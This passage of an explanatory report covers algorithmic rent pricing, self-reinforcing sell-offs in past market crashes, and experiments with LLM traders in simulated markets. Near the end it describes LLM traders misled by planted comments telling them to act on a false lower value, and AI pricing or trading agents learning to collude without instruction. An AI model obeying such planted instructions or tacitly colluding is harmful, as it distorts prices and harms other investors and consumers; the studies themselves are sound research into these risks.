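*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) combines records of which US property managers had adopted pricing software with data on rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, buildings with the software contained about a third of the flats in the data. The main products were RealPage's YieldStar and a rival, LRO, which RealPage bought in 2017. RealPage uses pooled rent data to help estimate how tenants respond to price, and managers reportedly accept 80 to 90% of its recommendations.

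In the recession of 2008–2010, buildings with the software charged lower rents and had fewer empty flats than similar buildings without it. In the recovery of 2014–2016, they charged higher rents and had more empty flats. They were adjusting faster to real changes in demand, not overshooting. This probably made rents swing more over the cycle and occupancy swing less. Yearly data would hide any week-to-week oscillation, but leases make it unlikely, because a landlord can reprice only flats that are vacant or up for renewal.

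Calder-Wang and Kim also found signs of coordination. Where more neighbouring buildings used the same product, its users charged higher rents and had more empty flats. Faster adjustment alone would not produce that combination, but higher costs in those neighbourhoods could. They therefore estimated how renters in ten cities choose between buildings, and tested whether the rents better fitted landlords maximising their own profits or their joint profit. Before the 2017 takeover, joint profit fitted better among users of the same product, but they found no significant evidence of coordination between users of the two products. After the takeover, the result for the merged company was inconclusive, perhaps because the two systems still ran separately. The estimated difference between joint and separate profit maximisation in 2019 was $25 per flat per month.

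The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), which also tries to isolate the effect of coordination, puts the cost higher, at $70 a month for flats in buildings with the software, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, whose work PYMNTS describes, offer a reason to expect a small effect. A nearly full building has little room for tenants who leave a more expensive one, so coordination has less competition to remove.

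*Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) points out that pooled data can also change rents without any coordination, because landlords who know more about demand may set different rents even when each pursues only its own profit. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the software, so they could test which description fitted the rents better but could not examine how the software calculated them.

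## How automatic selling feeds on itself in financial markets

In a financial market, a fall in price can force investors to sell, and their sales lower the price further. A moderate fall can then become a crash even if no more bad news arrives. This has happened several times since the 1980s, with rules and models far simpler than today's AI.

### Price impact, borrowing and the loop gain

Anyone who quickly sells a large holding runs out of buyers willing to pay the current price and has to accept less from the next ones. Price impact is how far a sale of a given size moves the price. It is small in a busy market and large in a thin one, where few buyers are ready to trade.

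Borrowing can force a fund to sell when prices fall. Suppose a fund has $20 million of its own capital and borrows $80 million to buy $100 million of shares, and its lender lets it hold shares worth no more than five times its capital. If share prices fall by 5%, the holdings are worth $95 million and the capital shrinks to $15 million, which supports only $75 million of shares, so the fund has to sell $20 million of them. In general, a fund that keeps its holdings at L times its capital sells L - 1 percent of them for every 1% fall in price. A fund with no debt doesn't have to sell anything unless its own rules require it.

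Now suppose that every 1% fall triggers sales that lower the price by a further g percent, so that g is again the loop gain. The total fall consists of the initial fall and everything the forced sales add to it:

Total fall = initial fall + g × total fall

so

Total fall = initial fall / (1 - g)

If bad news lowers prices by 4%, the total fall is 8% when g is 0.5 and 20% when g is 0.8. When g reaches 1, the formula no longer applies, and prices keep falling until the sellers run out of holdings, new buyers arrive or someone suspends the rule.

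The loop gain is the product of three quantities: the share of the market held by investors who follow the rule, the percentage of their holdings they sell for each 1% fall, and the percentage drop in price when investors sell 1% of the whole market. In the table, investors who follow the rule sell 2% of their holdings for each 1% fall, and the initial fall is 4%.

| Share of the market following the rule | Price fall when investors sell 1% of the market | Loop gain | Total fall |
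|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 0.06 | 4.3% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.2 | 5% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 0.5 | 8% |
| 10% | 4% | 0.8 | 20% |
| 10% | 5% | 1 | No limit |

When buyers are plentiful, tripling the number of investors who follow the rule makes little difference, but the rule becomes dangerous when trading is thin. Buyers also tend to withdraw during a sharp fall, so a loop gain estimated in a calm market is probably too low.

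*Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) compares a market where selling feeds on itself with London's Millennium Bridge, which began to sway on its opening day in 2000. Pedestrians adjusted their steps to the movement, which made the bridge sway more. Engineers later found that the swaying grew only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, and that ten more people made it grow much faster, so a test with 100 people would have suggested that the bridge was safe.

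### Limits on estimated losses

Banks and funds often limit their value at risk, commonly defined as the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one day in a hundred. If daily price changes follow a normal distribution, value at risk is 2.33 times the daily volatility times the value of the portfolio. A bank with a limit of $2.33 million can therefore hold $100 million of shares when volatility is 1% a day, but only $50 million when it is 2%. If volatility doubles, the bank has to sell half its shares, even if it has not lost any money. Its sales move the price, which raises measured volatility for every other bank with a similar limit.

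In *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics*, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2004) simulated a market with and without a value-at-risk limit. With the limit, prices were lower on average and more volatile, and trading was thinner. These effects were strongest during crises. A limit that makes sense for each bank can therefore make the whole market riskier.

In a later model, the effect depends on how much capital the institutions have. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, assume that the institutions are indifferent to risk, so only the risk limit makes them cut it. Institutions with plenty of capital buy when others sell, which keeps volatility below the level that news alone would cause. Once losses have used up much of their capital, they sell when prices fall, and volatility rises steeply. Even unrelated assets begin to fall together, because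 an institution that has to cut its risk sells all of them.

This is consistent with the earlier result because the comparisons are different. The 2004 simulations compare a market with limits to one without them, while the later model compares a market with constrained institutions to one without any institutions. Both are theoretical, and neither shows how much limits add to volatility in real markets. Regulators have nevertheless taken the danger seriously. According to Danielsson and Shin, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the UK authorities suspended for several weeks a test that required life insurers to show they could survive a further 25% fall in share prices.

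### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

In 1987, many American pension funds and other institutions used portfolio insurance, a rule that moves money out of shares as prices fall and back in as they rise. It imitates a put option, the right to sell at a fixed price. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated that year's crash, estimated that the rule covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, more than four times as much as at the start of the year. A typical model required an institution to sell more than 20% of its shares after a 10% fall. Some pension funds had bought more shares than they otherwise would have because they expected the insurance to get them out of the market in time.

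On Wednesday 14 October, the government announced an unexpectedly large trade deficit, and news broke of a bill to end tax benefits for company takeovers. Interest rates rose and share prices fell. By Friday's close the market was down about 10%, so the models required at least $12 billion of sales, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. That left at least $8 billion to sell on Monday. The specialists, the New York Stock Exchange dealers responsible for keeping trading orderly, had no more than $3 billion to buy with.

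Other traders understood portfolio insurance and could see that the insurers had fallen behind. According to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, some of them sold first, hoping to buy back more cheaply. On Monday, the insurers sold the equivalent of $4 billion of shares through index futures, which are contracts to trade a share index later at a price agreed now. That was more than 40% of the day's futures volume, excluding dealers trading for themselves. Three insurers also sold almost $2 billion of shares directly. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the underlying shares, which spread the selling from Chicago's futures market to New York's stock market.

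The Dow Jones index fell 22.6% that day and 31% over four trading days. American shares lost about $1 trillion in value, although only 3% of them were traded.

The crash also set off record margin calls, which are demands for cash to cover losses on futures. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) reports that they were about ten times their usual size. On Tuesday morning the Federal Reserve promised to supply the financial system with cash. It also pushed down short-term interest rates and encouraged banks to keep lending to securities firms. Citicorp's lending to those firms reached $1.4 billion that day, compared with a normal $200 million to $400 million. Prices began a sustained rise that afternoon, after many companies announced they would buy back their own shares.

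The CFTC, which regulates American futures markets, disputes in its *Summary of the Final Report on Stock Index Futures* (1988) that portfolio insurance caused the collapse. Its staff compared the timing of trades and prices through the day and found that the insurers' sales did not peak when futures prices were weakest. In the first half hour of Monday's trading, one mutual fund group sold almost three times as many shares as the traders who were buying futures and selling shares. The CFTC attributes the crash to "a massive change in investors' perceptions". The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where most of the futures traded, concluded in its *Final Report* (1988) that the futures market had probably absorbed more selling than it passed on, though both the exchange and the CFTC had a stake in the reputation of futures trading.

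The timing is weak evidence against the loop, because traders who anticipated the insurers' sales would have moved the price before the sales took place. The lack of a recovery is harder to explain if forced sales caused most of the fall, because prices should then have bounced back once the sales ended. The Dow lost 508 points on the day of the crash, and a week later it was only 55 points above that day's close. Share prices also fell in October in all 22 countries that Richard Roll studied. According to the economist Peter Fortune's 1993 review of the evidence, Roll found no significant link between the size of a country's fall and whether it had index futures or options.

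But news does not explain the whole fall either. Fortune calculated that the rise in interest rates should have lowered share prices by about 6.4% by Friday. If that had been the only news, and feedback had caused the rest of the 31% fall, the loop gain would have been 1 - 6.4/31, or about 0.8. This is best treated as an upper limit, since investors had other reasons to sell. Fortune also cites a study of more than 6,000 companies in which insiders bought an unusually large number of their own firms' shares that October. This suggests that the people who knew the companies best saw no reason for such a collapse.

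It is also unclear how so few insured shares, around 3% of the market according to Danielsson and Shin, could have done so much damage. If selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 1%, the loop gain at that share is negligible (first row of the table). Gennotte and Leland (1990), in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, propose that investors form their expectations partly from prices. Someone who sees a fall and doesn't know that a rule caused it may take it for bad news and refuse to buy. This makes price impact much larger, so in their model a crash can happen with relatively little automatic selling. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, found that the 1987 fall was consistent with a model of price impact that adjusts for how fast different markets trade. Portfolio insurance probably made the crash worse, but by how much is uncertain.

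### The quantitative funds of August 2007

In August 2007, some hedge funds that chose shares by statistical rules lost large sums within days. They bought shares their models rated as cheap and bet against those rated as expensive, in roughly equal amounts, so that a rise or fall in the whole market would not affect them much. Many used similar data and models, so they had similar holdings. Because each bet earned little, they borrowed heavily.

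The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo proposed the most widely cited explanation. One or more large funds probably had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on unrelated investments such as mortgage debt. Their sales lowered the prices of shares other quantitative funds owned, and their purchases raised the prices of shares those funds had bet against. The other funds lost money on both and had to reduce their positions, which caused further losses. *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides by Danielsson (2026), also describes funds with the same strategies selling together.

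Khandani and Lo did not have the funds' trading records, so they simulated a simple strategy that buys shares that have recently done badly and bets against those that have done well. Without borrowing, the strategy lost nearly 7% between 7 and 9 August. A fund with positions four times as large relative to its capital would have lost more than a quarter of that capital in those three days. On 10 August, the simulated strategy recovered most of the loss, but a fund that had already cut its positions gained little from the recovery. The quick recovery suggests that forced trading had moved the prices, since bad news about the companies would not have disappeared in a day.

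The funds in this episode owned the same shares, so they would have hurt one another even if their selling rules had set different limits and forced them to sell at different points.

### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. According to a joint report that the two US market regulators published that September, investors were already nervous about Greek government debt when a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The company set its program to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

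High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. These firms try to hold few contracts, and only briefly, so they soon resold them, often to one another. The reselling raised trading volume, although few new buyers had arrived. The mutual fund's program sold faster as volume rose, on the assumption that higher volume meant the market could absorb more. If reselling doubled the volume, the program would double its sales too, so the selling fed on itself through volume as well as price.

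The futures fell by more than 5% in less than five minutes, and at its lowest point the Dow was down almost 1,000 points on the day. Some shares traded at a cent because the firms that normally bought them had switched off their systems. The futures exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices soon recovered most of the loss.

The exchange disputed the emphasis on one seller, noting that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he intended to cancel, and he pleaded guilty to market manipulation in 2016. His orders may have made the market more fragile, but that does not rule out the regulators' explanation.

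The exchange's percentages are also less reassuring than they seem, because total volume can overstate how much a market can absorb. If fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth, a sale can be a small part of volume but a large part of what buyers who intend to hold them are willing to take. Kyle and Obizhaeva found that the price fell somewhat more than their model predicted for a sale of that size, perhaps because the selling was too fast. Danielsson and colleagues conjecture that there was a feedback loop similar to the one in 1987, but regard the causes as more complex.

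### UK pension funds in September 2022

Many British pension schemes promise their members a fixed income in retirement. When long-term interest rates fall, a scheme needs more money today to cover those promises. To hedge this risk, schemes invested in funds that held long-term UK government bonds (gilts), which gain value when interest rates fall. The funds borrowed to buy extra gilts so that the schemes could keep some money in shares and other investments. This is called liability-driven investment. By 2022, a large part of the market for long-term gilts depended on schemes with the same kind of obligation and hedge.

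On 23 September, the government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Investors sold gilts, prices fell, and the funds' lenders demanded more collateral. Some funds asked pension schemes for cash, but many schemes needed days or weeks to provide it. The funds sold gilts in the meantime, which lowered prices further and led to new demands for collateral.

The interest rate on 30-year gilts rose from about 3.8% to about 5% in less than a week. That rise would reduce the value of a 30-year bond paying 3.8% interest by about 18%. A fund with gilts worth three times its capital would lose more than half of that capital. To restore that ratio, it would have to sell gilts worth 36% of its original holdings. The fund would therefore sell 2% of its holdings for every 1% fall in gilt prices, the same rate as a typical portfolio insurer in 1987.

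The Bank of England ended the spiral on 28 September by offering to buy long-dated gilts. The 30-year rate fell by about a percentage point that day. The Bank had initially said it might buy up to £65 billion, but it bought only about £19 billion before closing the scheme in mid-October. The announcement of the tax cuts started the fall in gilt prices, but few people dispute that forced sales made it worse. Most of the pension schemes had enough wealth. Higher interest rates had reduced the cost of their promises, often by more than their investments had lost, but the schemes couldn't use that gain to meet a demand for cash.

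### Which kind of similarity mattered

| Episode | What the sellers had in common | Duration of the main fall | Size of the fall | What helped to end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1987 | A selling rule | Four trading days | 31% (Dow Jones index) | Federal Reserve support and company buybacks |
| August 2007 | Holdings and heavy borrowing | Three days | Nearly 7% (simulated strategy, before borrowing) | Probably the end of forced trading |
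| May 2010 | Fast trading and small inventories | Under five minutes | More than 5% (index futures) | A five-second pause in trading |
| September 2022 | Holdings, borrowing and collateral rules | Less than a week | About 18% (30-year gilt) | Bank of England purchases |

Similar forecasts played at most an indirect part in these sales. The quantitative funds' models led them to buy the same shares, but losses and borrowing limits caused the selling. In 1987 and 2022, rules and collateral demands drove the sales, so measuring whether the institutions' forecasting models made correlated errors would not have revealed the danger.

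None of these episodes required an advanced model. Portfolio insurance relied on an option-pricing method from 1973, and the mutual fund's program in 2010 needed little more than a count of recent trades. Better technology mainly shortened the time available for buyers to appear. Companies had more than a day to announce buybacks in 1987, but the exchange's software had to act within seconds in 2010.

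### What carries over to AI systems

Funds that use AI forecasts would still face limits set by lenders and supervisors, so even funds with different AI models could be forced to sell at the same time. But two pension funds without debt could run the same model and do no harm in a crash, as long as neither has to act on the model's forecast. The danger is greatest when AI leads funds to similar holdings and the funds also borrow to increase them, as the quantitative funds did with simpler models.

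More accurate prediction could make a fall worse. In 1987, some traders correctly forecast that portfolio insurers would sell, and sold ahead of them. Suppose forced sales alone produce a loop gain of 0.5, and traders who foresee them add sales half as large. The gain rises to 0.75, and the temporary fall grows from two to four times the initial fall. A firm whose AI system is good at recognising which funds will soon have to sell has a reason to sell before they do.

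Danielsson argues that AI would respond to a shock by choosing whether to sell or stay invested. If the shock looks small, holding or even buying is more profitable, and AI would steady the market. If survival is at stake, AI would sell quickly, because the first to sell gets the best price. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion. Danielsson expects similar models to make the same choice together, compressing a crisis from days or weeks into minutes or hours. This prediction is based on incentives rather than measurements, and few financial firms yet let AI agents trade by themselves. Experiments with AI traders in simulated markets can test parts of the argument.

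Danielsson also considers people more varied in their reactions than AI, and therefore more stabilising. The evidence from the 1987 crash is mixed. In a survey by Robert Shiller soon afterwards, many investors said they had reacted more to falling prices than to any particular news. But according to the CFTC, many portfolio insurers abandoned their rule or sold less than it required, and the crash would presumably have been worse if they had followed it. An AI system would sell less than its rule required only if its owner had allowed it to depart from the rule and it had learned when to do so from a history that contains very few crashes.

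A market recovers when someone is willing to buy from the forced sellers. An AI system might be better than a person at recognising that a price has fallen because of a collateral demand rather than bad news. But to act on that, it needs cash or a reliable lender, and an owner who will accept losses for days or weeks while the price keeps falling. Pension funds without debt, companies buying back their own shares and central banks can wait that long, but a fund that has borrowed heavily or has a daily loss limit cannot, even if its forecast is right.

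## AI traders in theory, experiments and simulated markets

Few financial firms let AI trade on its own, so most evidence on how many AI traders would behave together comes from simulated markets. In a simulation, researchers know an asset's true value and can run the same trading day many times. In some experiments AI traders keep prices close to the true value, and in others their reaction to a false headline causes a crash.

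### What different models' trades have in common

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split each trade into a part that corrects mispricing and a remainder. They observe a trader in many situations and use a regression to estimate λ, the number of shares the trader buys on average for each dollar by which the true value exceeds the price. Then

Trade = λ × (true value - price) + remainder

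If λ is 1.5 shares per dollar and a share worth $120 trades at $100, the $20 gap accounts for a purchase of 30 shares. If a trader buys 40, the remainder is 10. The remainder may reflect a recent trend, an analyst's opinion or a shortage of cash, so it isn't necessarily a mistake. Across many traders, unrelated remainders cancel, but any part the traders have in common does not. The variance formula for the retailers' forecasts applies here too.

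Ross and colleagues gave seven LLMs 64 scenarios with different gaps, trends, volatility and analyst views. They asked each model five times per scenario, averaged its answers, and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs. More capable pairs had more strongly correlated remainders, whether capability was measured by scores on a general exam or by users' votes in head-to-head comparisons. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging more models could reduce the variance of the remainder from 0.021 for a single model to no lower than 0.010. That implies an average correlation of about 0.48, so even a very large group would reduce the variance only about as much as two independent traders would.

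The result fits Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate LLMs share more errors, but the evidence is limited. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can affect many of them. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies. Any seven of them include only three same-company pairs, which is too few to rule out a company effect. Averaging five answers also removes some of the randomness that would make real traders differ. The correlation between single trades could range from about 0.16, if chance explained all the differences between the models' averages, to 0.48, if it explained none.

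As with forecasts, a higher correlation does not necessarily make a market riskier, because a better model's residuals may also be smaller. Ross and colleagues accept this, but they report the shared variance only for all the models together. Their results therefore show that capable models have more in common, but not whether the shared part moves prices more.

### Sound and misleading information

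In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues mixed AI traders, all running the same model, with noise traders, who buy and sell at random. The asset's true value started at $100, rose to $120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to $90 after two-thirds. The AI traders saw an imprecise estimate of this value. As AI traders replaced noise traders, the price followed the true value more closely. The table shows the results with AI traders only, from five runs per model.

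| Model | Shares bought per dollar of gap (λ) | Remaining pricing error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 |

The most aggressive model did best, but aggression helps only up to a point. In this market the price moves by the average order times a price impact δ, so without remainders each gap is (1 - δλ) times the previous one. The price overshoots if δλ is above 1, and the swings grow if it is above 2, as they did for the shippers choosing between two ports.

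Ross and colleagues then had every trader read eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. When the true value rose to $120, a trader who believed the comments and took off a quarter would have valued the share at $90 and sold it at $100, although it was cheap. With only AI traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. Every order pushed the price in the right direction when the comments were mixed and harmless, but with the misleading comments, 68% of orders did so for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

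This experiment used three models and only three runs per setting. The comments also included an instruction to act on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured whether the traders followed instructions. Noise traders could not be misled because they read nothing, but people given the same instruction might also have sold.

No market in the study mixed different companies' models, so the study does not show whether variety would have helped. Ross and colleagues' theory suggests that it would help only partly, because traders using different models would still receive the same news. The traders in the study also all started with the same cash and shares, so they reached their limits at similar times. This would have made them trade alike whichever model they used, as shared holdings did for the quantitative funds in 2007.

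### Traders that do not copy can still err together

AI traders seem less inclined than people to follow the crowd. In a Federal Reserve working paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) had LLMs repeat an experiment that economists had earlier run with finance professionals. Participants traded in turn, and each could see the earlier trades and a private signal about whether the asset was valuable. Participants were herding if they ignored their own signal to follow the majority.

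*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) reports that the LLMs acted on their own signal in 61 to 97% of decisions, compared with 46 to 51% for the professionals. The LLMs made the same trade whatever their signal in 0 to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals.

Herding can be rational. In one version of the experiment, the dealer setting the price doubted that earlier trades contained any information, so the price reacted to them too slowly and traders could profit by copying them. Hansen and Lee found that LLMs herded profitably when explicitly guided to maximise profit. An investment fund would probably give its AI traders the same instruction.

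The larger problem is that the experimenters drew each private signal separately. Suppose 11 traders each receive a signal that is right 70% of the time, and all follow it. If the signals are independent, a majority of the traders is wrong about 8% of the time, and all 11 are wrong about twice in a million. If all 11 instead read the same document, and it is misleading 30% of the time, they are all wrong 30% of the time, again without any copying. In a discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Liu notes that almost all the information available to AI is public. In practice, a private signal like those in the experiment would often be a model's reading of a report that other firms' models have also read.

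Liu also notes that the human results date from before 2009, and suggests that the professionals who help to train LLMs may have taught them not to herd. Other experiments suggest that LLMs do herd. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents took turns choosing items from a catalogue and saw how many earlier agents had recommended each item. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), Ren, Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which LLMs copied whatever analyst rating they were shown, even a fake one. None of the studies they reviewed had measured herding among AI agents in a live market.

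### How many agents it takes to cause a crash

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, first tested how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash manage a holding of 300 shares. When shown an unsourced report that the company was under investigation, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold in 77% of cases, nearly always the whole holding. Without the report, the models behaved less alike. Luna did nothing, DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if it was already losing money, and Gemini often bought after a fall.

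The models sometimes seemed cautious about false news only because they had memorised the story. Wang and Saxena replayed a false message that hackers had posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013. When the message named Barack Obama, Gemini sold in 28% of decisions, and in most of the others it recognised the hoax. When the message said "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of decisions. A firm that tests its system on famous hoaxes could therefore overestimate how well it will handle a new one.

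Wang and Saxena then placed agents with these measured habits in a simulated market for one share worth $100. Value traders bought whenever the price fell below $100, and each agent made a decision every four minutes. A fall of at least 5% counted as a flash crash.

| DeepSeek agents | Runs with a flash crash after the fake headline |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 or more | 100% |

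Two hundred agents hold 60,000 shares. When an ordinary seller sold twice that number over ten minutes, the price fell by only 2.6%. The agents lowered the price more because each sold everything in one order, and all the orders arrived within a single four-minute cycle, faster than the value traders could buy.

The agents could also deepen a crash they had not started. A large outside sale lowered the price by 9.2% without any agents and by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents, many of which sold as their losses grew. Luna agents added nothing, because they ignored price movements. Wang and Saxena tested several ways of making the agents less alike:

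| Agents | Runs with a flash crash after the headline (200 agents) | Price fall after the outside sale (400 agents) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek only | 92% | 17.3% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek with five investor personalities | 4% | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek with decision cycles of 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13.3% |

Mixing the three models reduced the damage from the outside sale, to which they reacted differently, but it didn't help against the headline, because all three sold in response. Telling some agents to act as long-term savers or value investors helped far more against the headline than using other suppliers' models. But these changes mainly raised the number of agents needed for a crash. The market still crashed in every run with 400 agents using the five personalities, and in 97% of runs with 600 agents on varied decision cycles.

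The thresholds apply to a thinly traded share. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. That number is about 1% of the AI trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but they would all have to hold the same share and act on the same headline. The simulated agents were also unusually clumsy sellers. When each split its sale into four orders, 200 agents caused no crashes.

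A badly designed control rule did more harm than any of the models. When Wang and Saxena added a rule that sold an agent's shares after a 3% loss, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half, because each round of sales pushed other agents' losses past 3%. A rule that instead stopped the agents from trading after the same loss prevented most of the extra fall.

### Similar internal representations

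Two AI systems may make different forecasts on ordinary days and still fail together in a crisis. In *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, Qiu and Han (2026) describe one way this could happen. In their model, each system first turns market data into features, such as "heavy selling" or "rising volatility", which form its internal representation of the market. It then multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a forecast.

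Suppose two funds' systems have the same features but different weights, so that one treats heavy selling as a bad sign and the other treats it as a chance to buy. Their forecasts will usually differ. But if neither system has a feature for lenders' demands for collateral, both will miss a crisis that begins with those demands. A supervisor who compared only their everyday forecasts would overestimate how much the funds differ.

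Qiu and Han prove a limit on how far two forecasts can differ:

Difference in forecasts ≤ C₁ × difference in weights + C₂ × difference in features

C₁ and C₂ are constants. The formula implies that similar features leave less room for disagreement, but not that disagreement disappears in a crisis, when features may take extreme values that magnify any difference in weights. Qiu and Han also propose that crash risk rises sharply once the similarity between systems' features passes a critical level. They design a test that would compare groups of traders with equally varied forecasts but different degrees of similarity in their features. They report no results from it, although they treat the critical level as established in their conclusion.

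Their trading rule poses a more familiar danger because it ties positions to volatility. Without trading costs, each system's position is its forecast divided by γσ², where γ is its risk aversion and σ is recent volatility. If volatility halves, the position quadruples for the same forecast. If similar forecasts make prices rise smoothly, measured volatility falls and every fund buys more. When volatility later doubles, the rule cuts positions by three-quarters, more than the value-at-risk limit requires. Funds that share the rule would all make this cut even if their features had nothing in common.

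### Bubbles among AI traders

Early experiments suggested that AI traders would calm markets, but results were less uniform when more models were tested. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), one of the early experiments, reports prices close to the true value, with smaller bubbles and less varied strategies than among human traders.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, had six LLMs forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods. The asset pays an average of 3 per period, the interest rate is 5%, and the price depends on the forecasts:

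Price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63/1.05 = 60, which is the asset's true value. If everyone raises their forecast by 10, the price rises by 9.5, so the higher forecast nearly comes true (a loop gain of about 0.95). Traders who expect a rise to continue can push the price far above 60.

Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, each in a separate market. Five produced bubbles, in which the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Three others, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, kept the price at or very near 60. The remaining seven avoided bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased. People had produced bubbles in five of six markets. Models of middling ability seemed most likely to produce bubbles, because they could project a trend but did not work out the true value. However, the true value in these markets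 can be found with one division, unlike that of a real share.

The most stable markets were among the most uniform, because six copies of a model that always forecasts 60 cannot start a bubble. When Saxena and colleagues combined six different models, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs, although only two of the models produced bubbles on their own. In these mixed markets, the better models also began to follow the trend.

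They did so because each model earned more the closer its forecast was to the actual price, and forecasting 60 is a poor strategy while others are driving the price to 500. Gemini tried to predict what the others would forecast when it was placed in markets with five copies of Qwen3-14B, a bubble-prone model. It earned 536 per period, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini in the same position. Gemini also made the price swings larger, while GPT-5 Mini made them smaller.

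Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, let LLMs trade shares with a constant value of 14. The LLMs tended to expect recent price rises to continue, and acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors do. In markets of 20 identical traders, the typical pricing error was almost zero with DeepSeek V3, about 11 with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and about 0.2 with the newer Llama 3.3 70B. An update to one widely used model could therefore change how a whole market behaves. When a market mixed two models, its error often fell between the errors each model produced alone, but was sometimes about as large as the worse model's.

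### Why AI could make crises faster

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* that AI will make crises faster and more severe without creating new causes for them. A simple example with invented payoffs shows why small differences in belief matter.

| | Other funds hold | Other funds sell |
|---|---|---|
| This fund holds | Gains 2 | Loses 20 |
| This fund sells | Breaks even | Loses 5 |

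If the fund thinks the others will sell with probability p, its expected payoff is 2(1 - p) - 20p from holding and -5p from selling, so selling is better once p exceeds 2/17, or about 12%. If the funds' estimates of p differ, some sell while others hold, and sellers have time to find buyers. Funds that use the same model reach the 12% threshold together and sell at the same time. The effect is stronger if they know they share a model, because a fund whose model is about to recommend selling can infer that the others' models are too.

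The example also fits Danielsson's expectation that AI would steady the market after a small shock, because the funds all hold as long as every fund's estimate stays below 12%. A market could therefore look safer for years while the risk of a severe crisis grew.

Nobody has observed such a crisis, but Wang and Saxena's simulation supports the prediction about speed. The outside sale lowered the price by 17.3% when 400 DeepSeek agents made decisions every four minutes, and by 35.9% when they made decisions every minute. The faster agents sold again before the value traders had absorbed the previous sales.

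### Similarity by accident and coordination by learning

The traders in most of these experiments acted alike because they had similar models or read the same news. AI traders can also learn to coordinate, because each earns more when the others trade less aggressively. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated speculators that learned by trial and error. They earned higher profits than they would have under competition, although they had no agreement and could not communicate.

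Suppose two speculators know that a share is worth $12 more than its price, and each block of shares they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys four blocks, the price rises by $8, and each earns 4 × $4 = $16. If each buys only three, the price rises by $6 and each earns 3 × $6 = $18. But either could earn $20.25 by buying four and a half blocks while the other buys three. Dou and colleagues found that AI speculators could learn to deter this. When the price moved more than expected, they traded aggressively for a while, which made the extra buying unprofitable.

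The speculators can also reach the same outcome without deterrence. A speculator that loses money on a large trade through bad luck may wrongly learn that large trades are unprofitable and stop trying them. If all the speculators learn this, they all trade cautiously and earn high profits, but only because they share a flaw in how they learn. An investigator could tell the two cases apart by making one speculator trade more aggressively. The others would retaliate if they had learned to coordinate, but would have no reason to if they only shared the flaw.

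LLMs can coordinate too. Ren and colleagues cite experiments in which GPT-4 agents that set prices for competing firms soon charged more than the competitive level without being told to. They also cite experiments in which sellers colluded much more when they could exchange messages.

Coordination of this kind harms a market differently from a shared error. In the example, the price closes only half of the $12 gap instead of two-thirds, so other investors learn less from it about what the share is worth, but it does not crash. Using different models may not prevent this coordination, because two unlike systems can each learn that trading less is more profitable.

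## Why firms choose the same model

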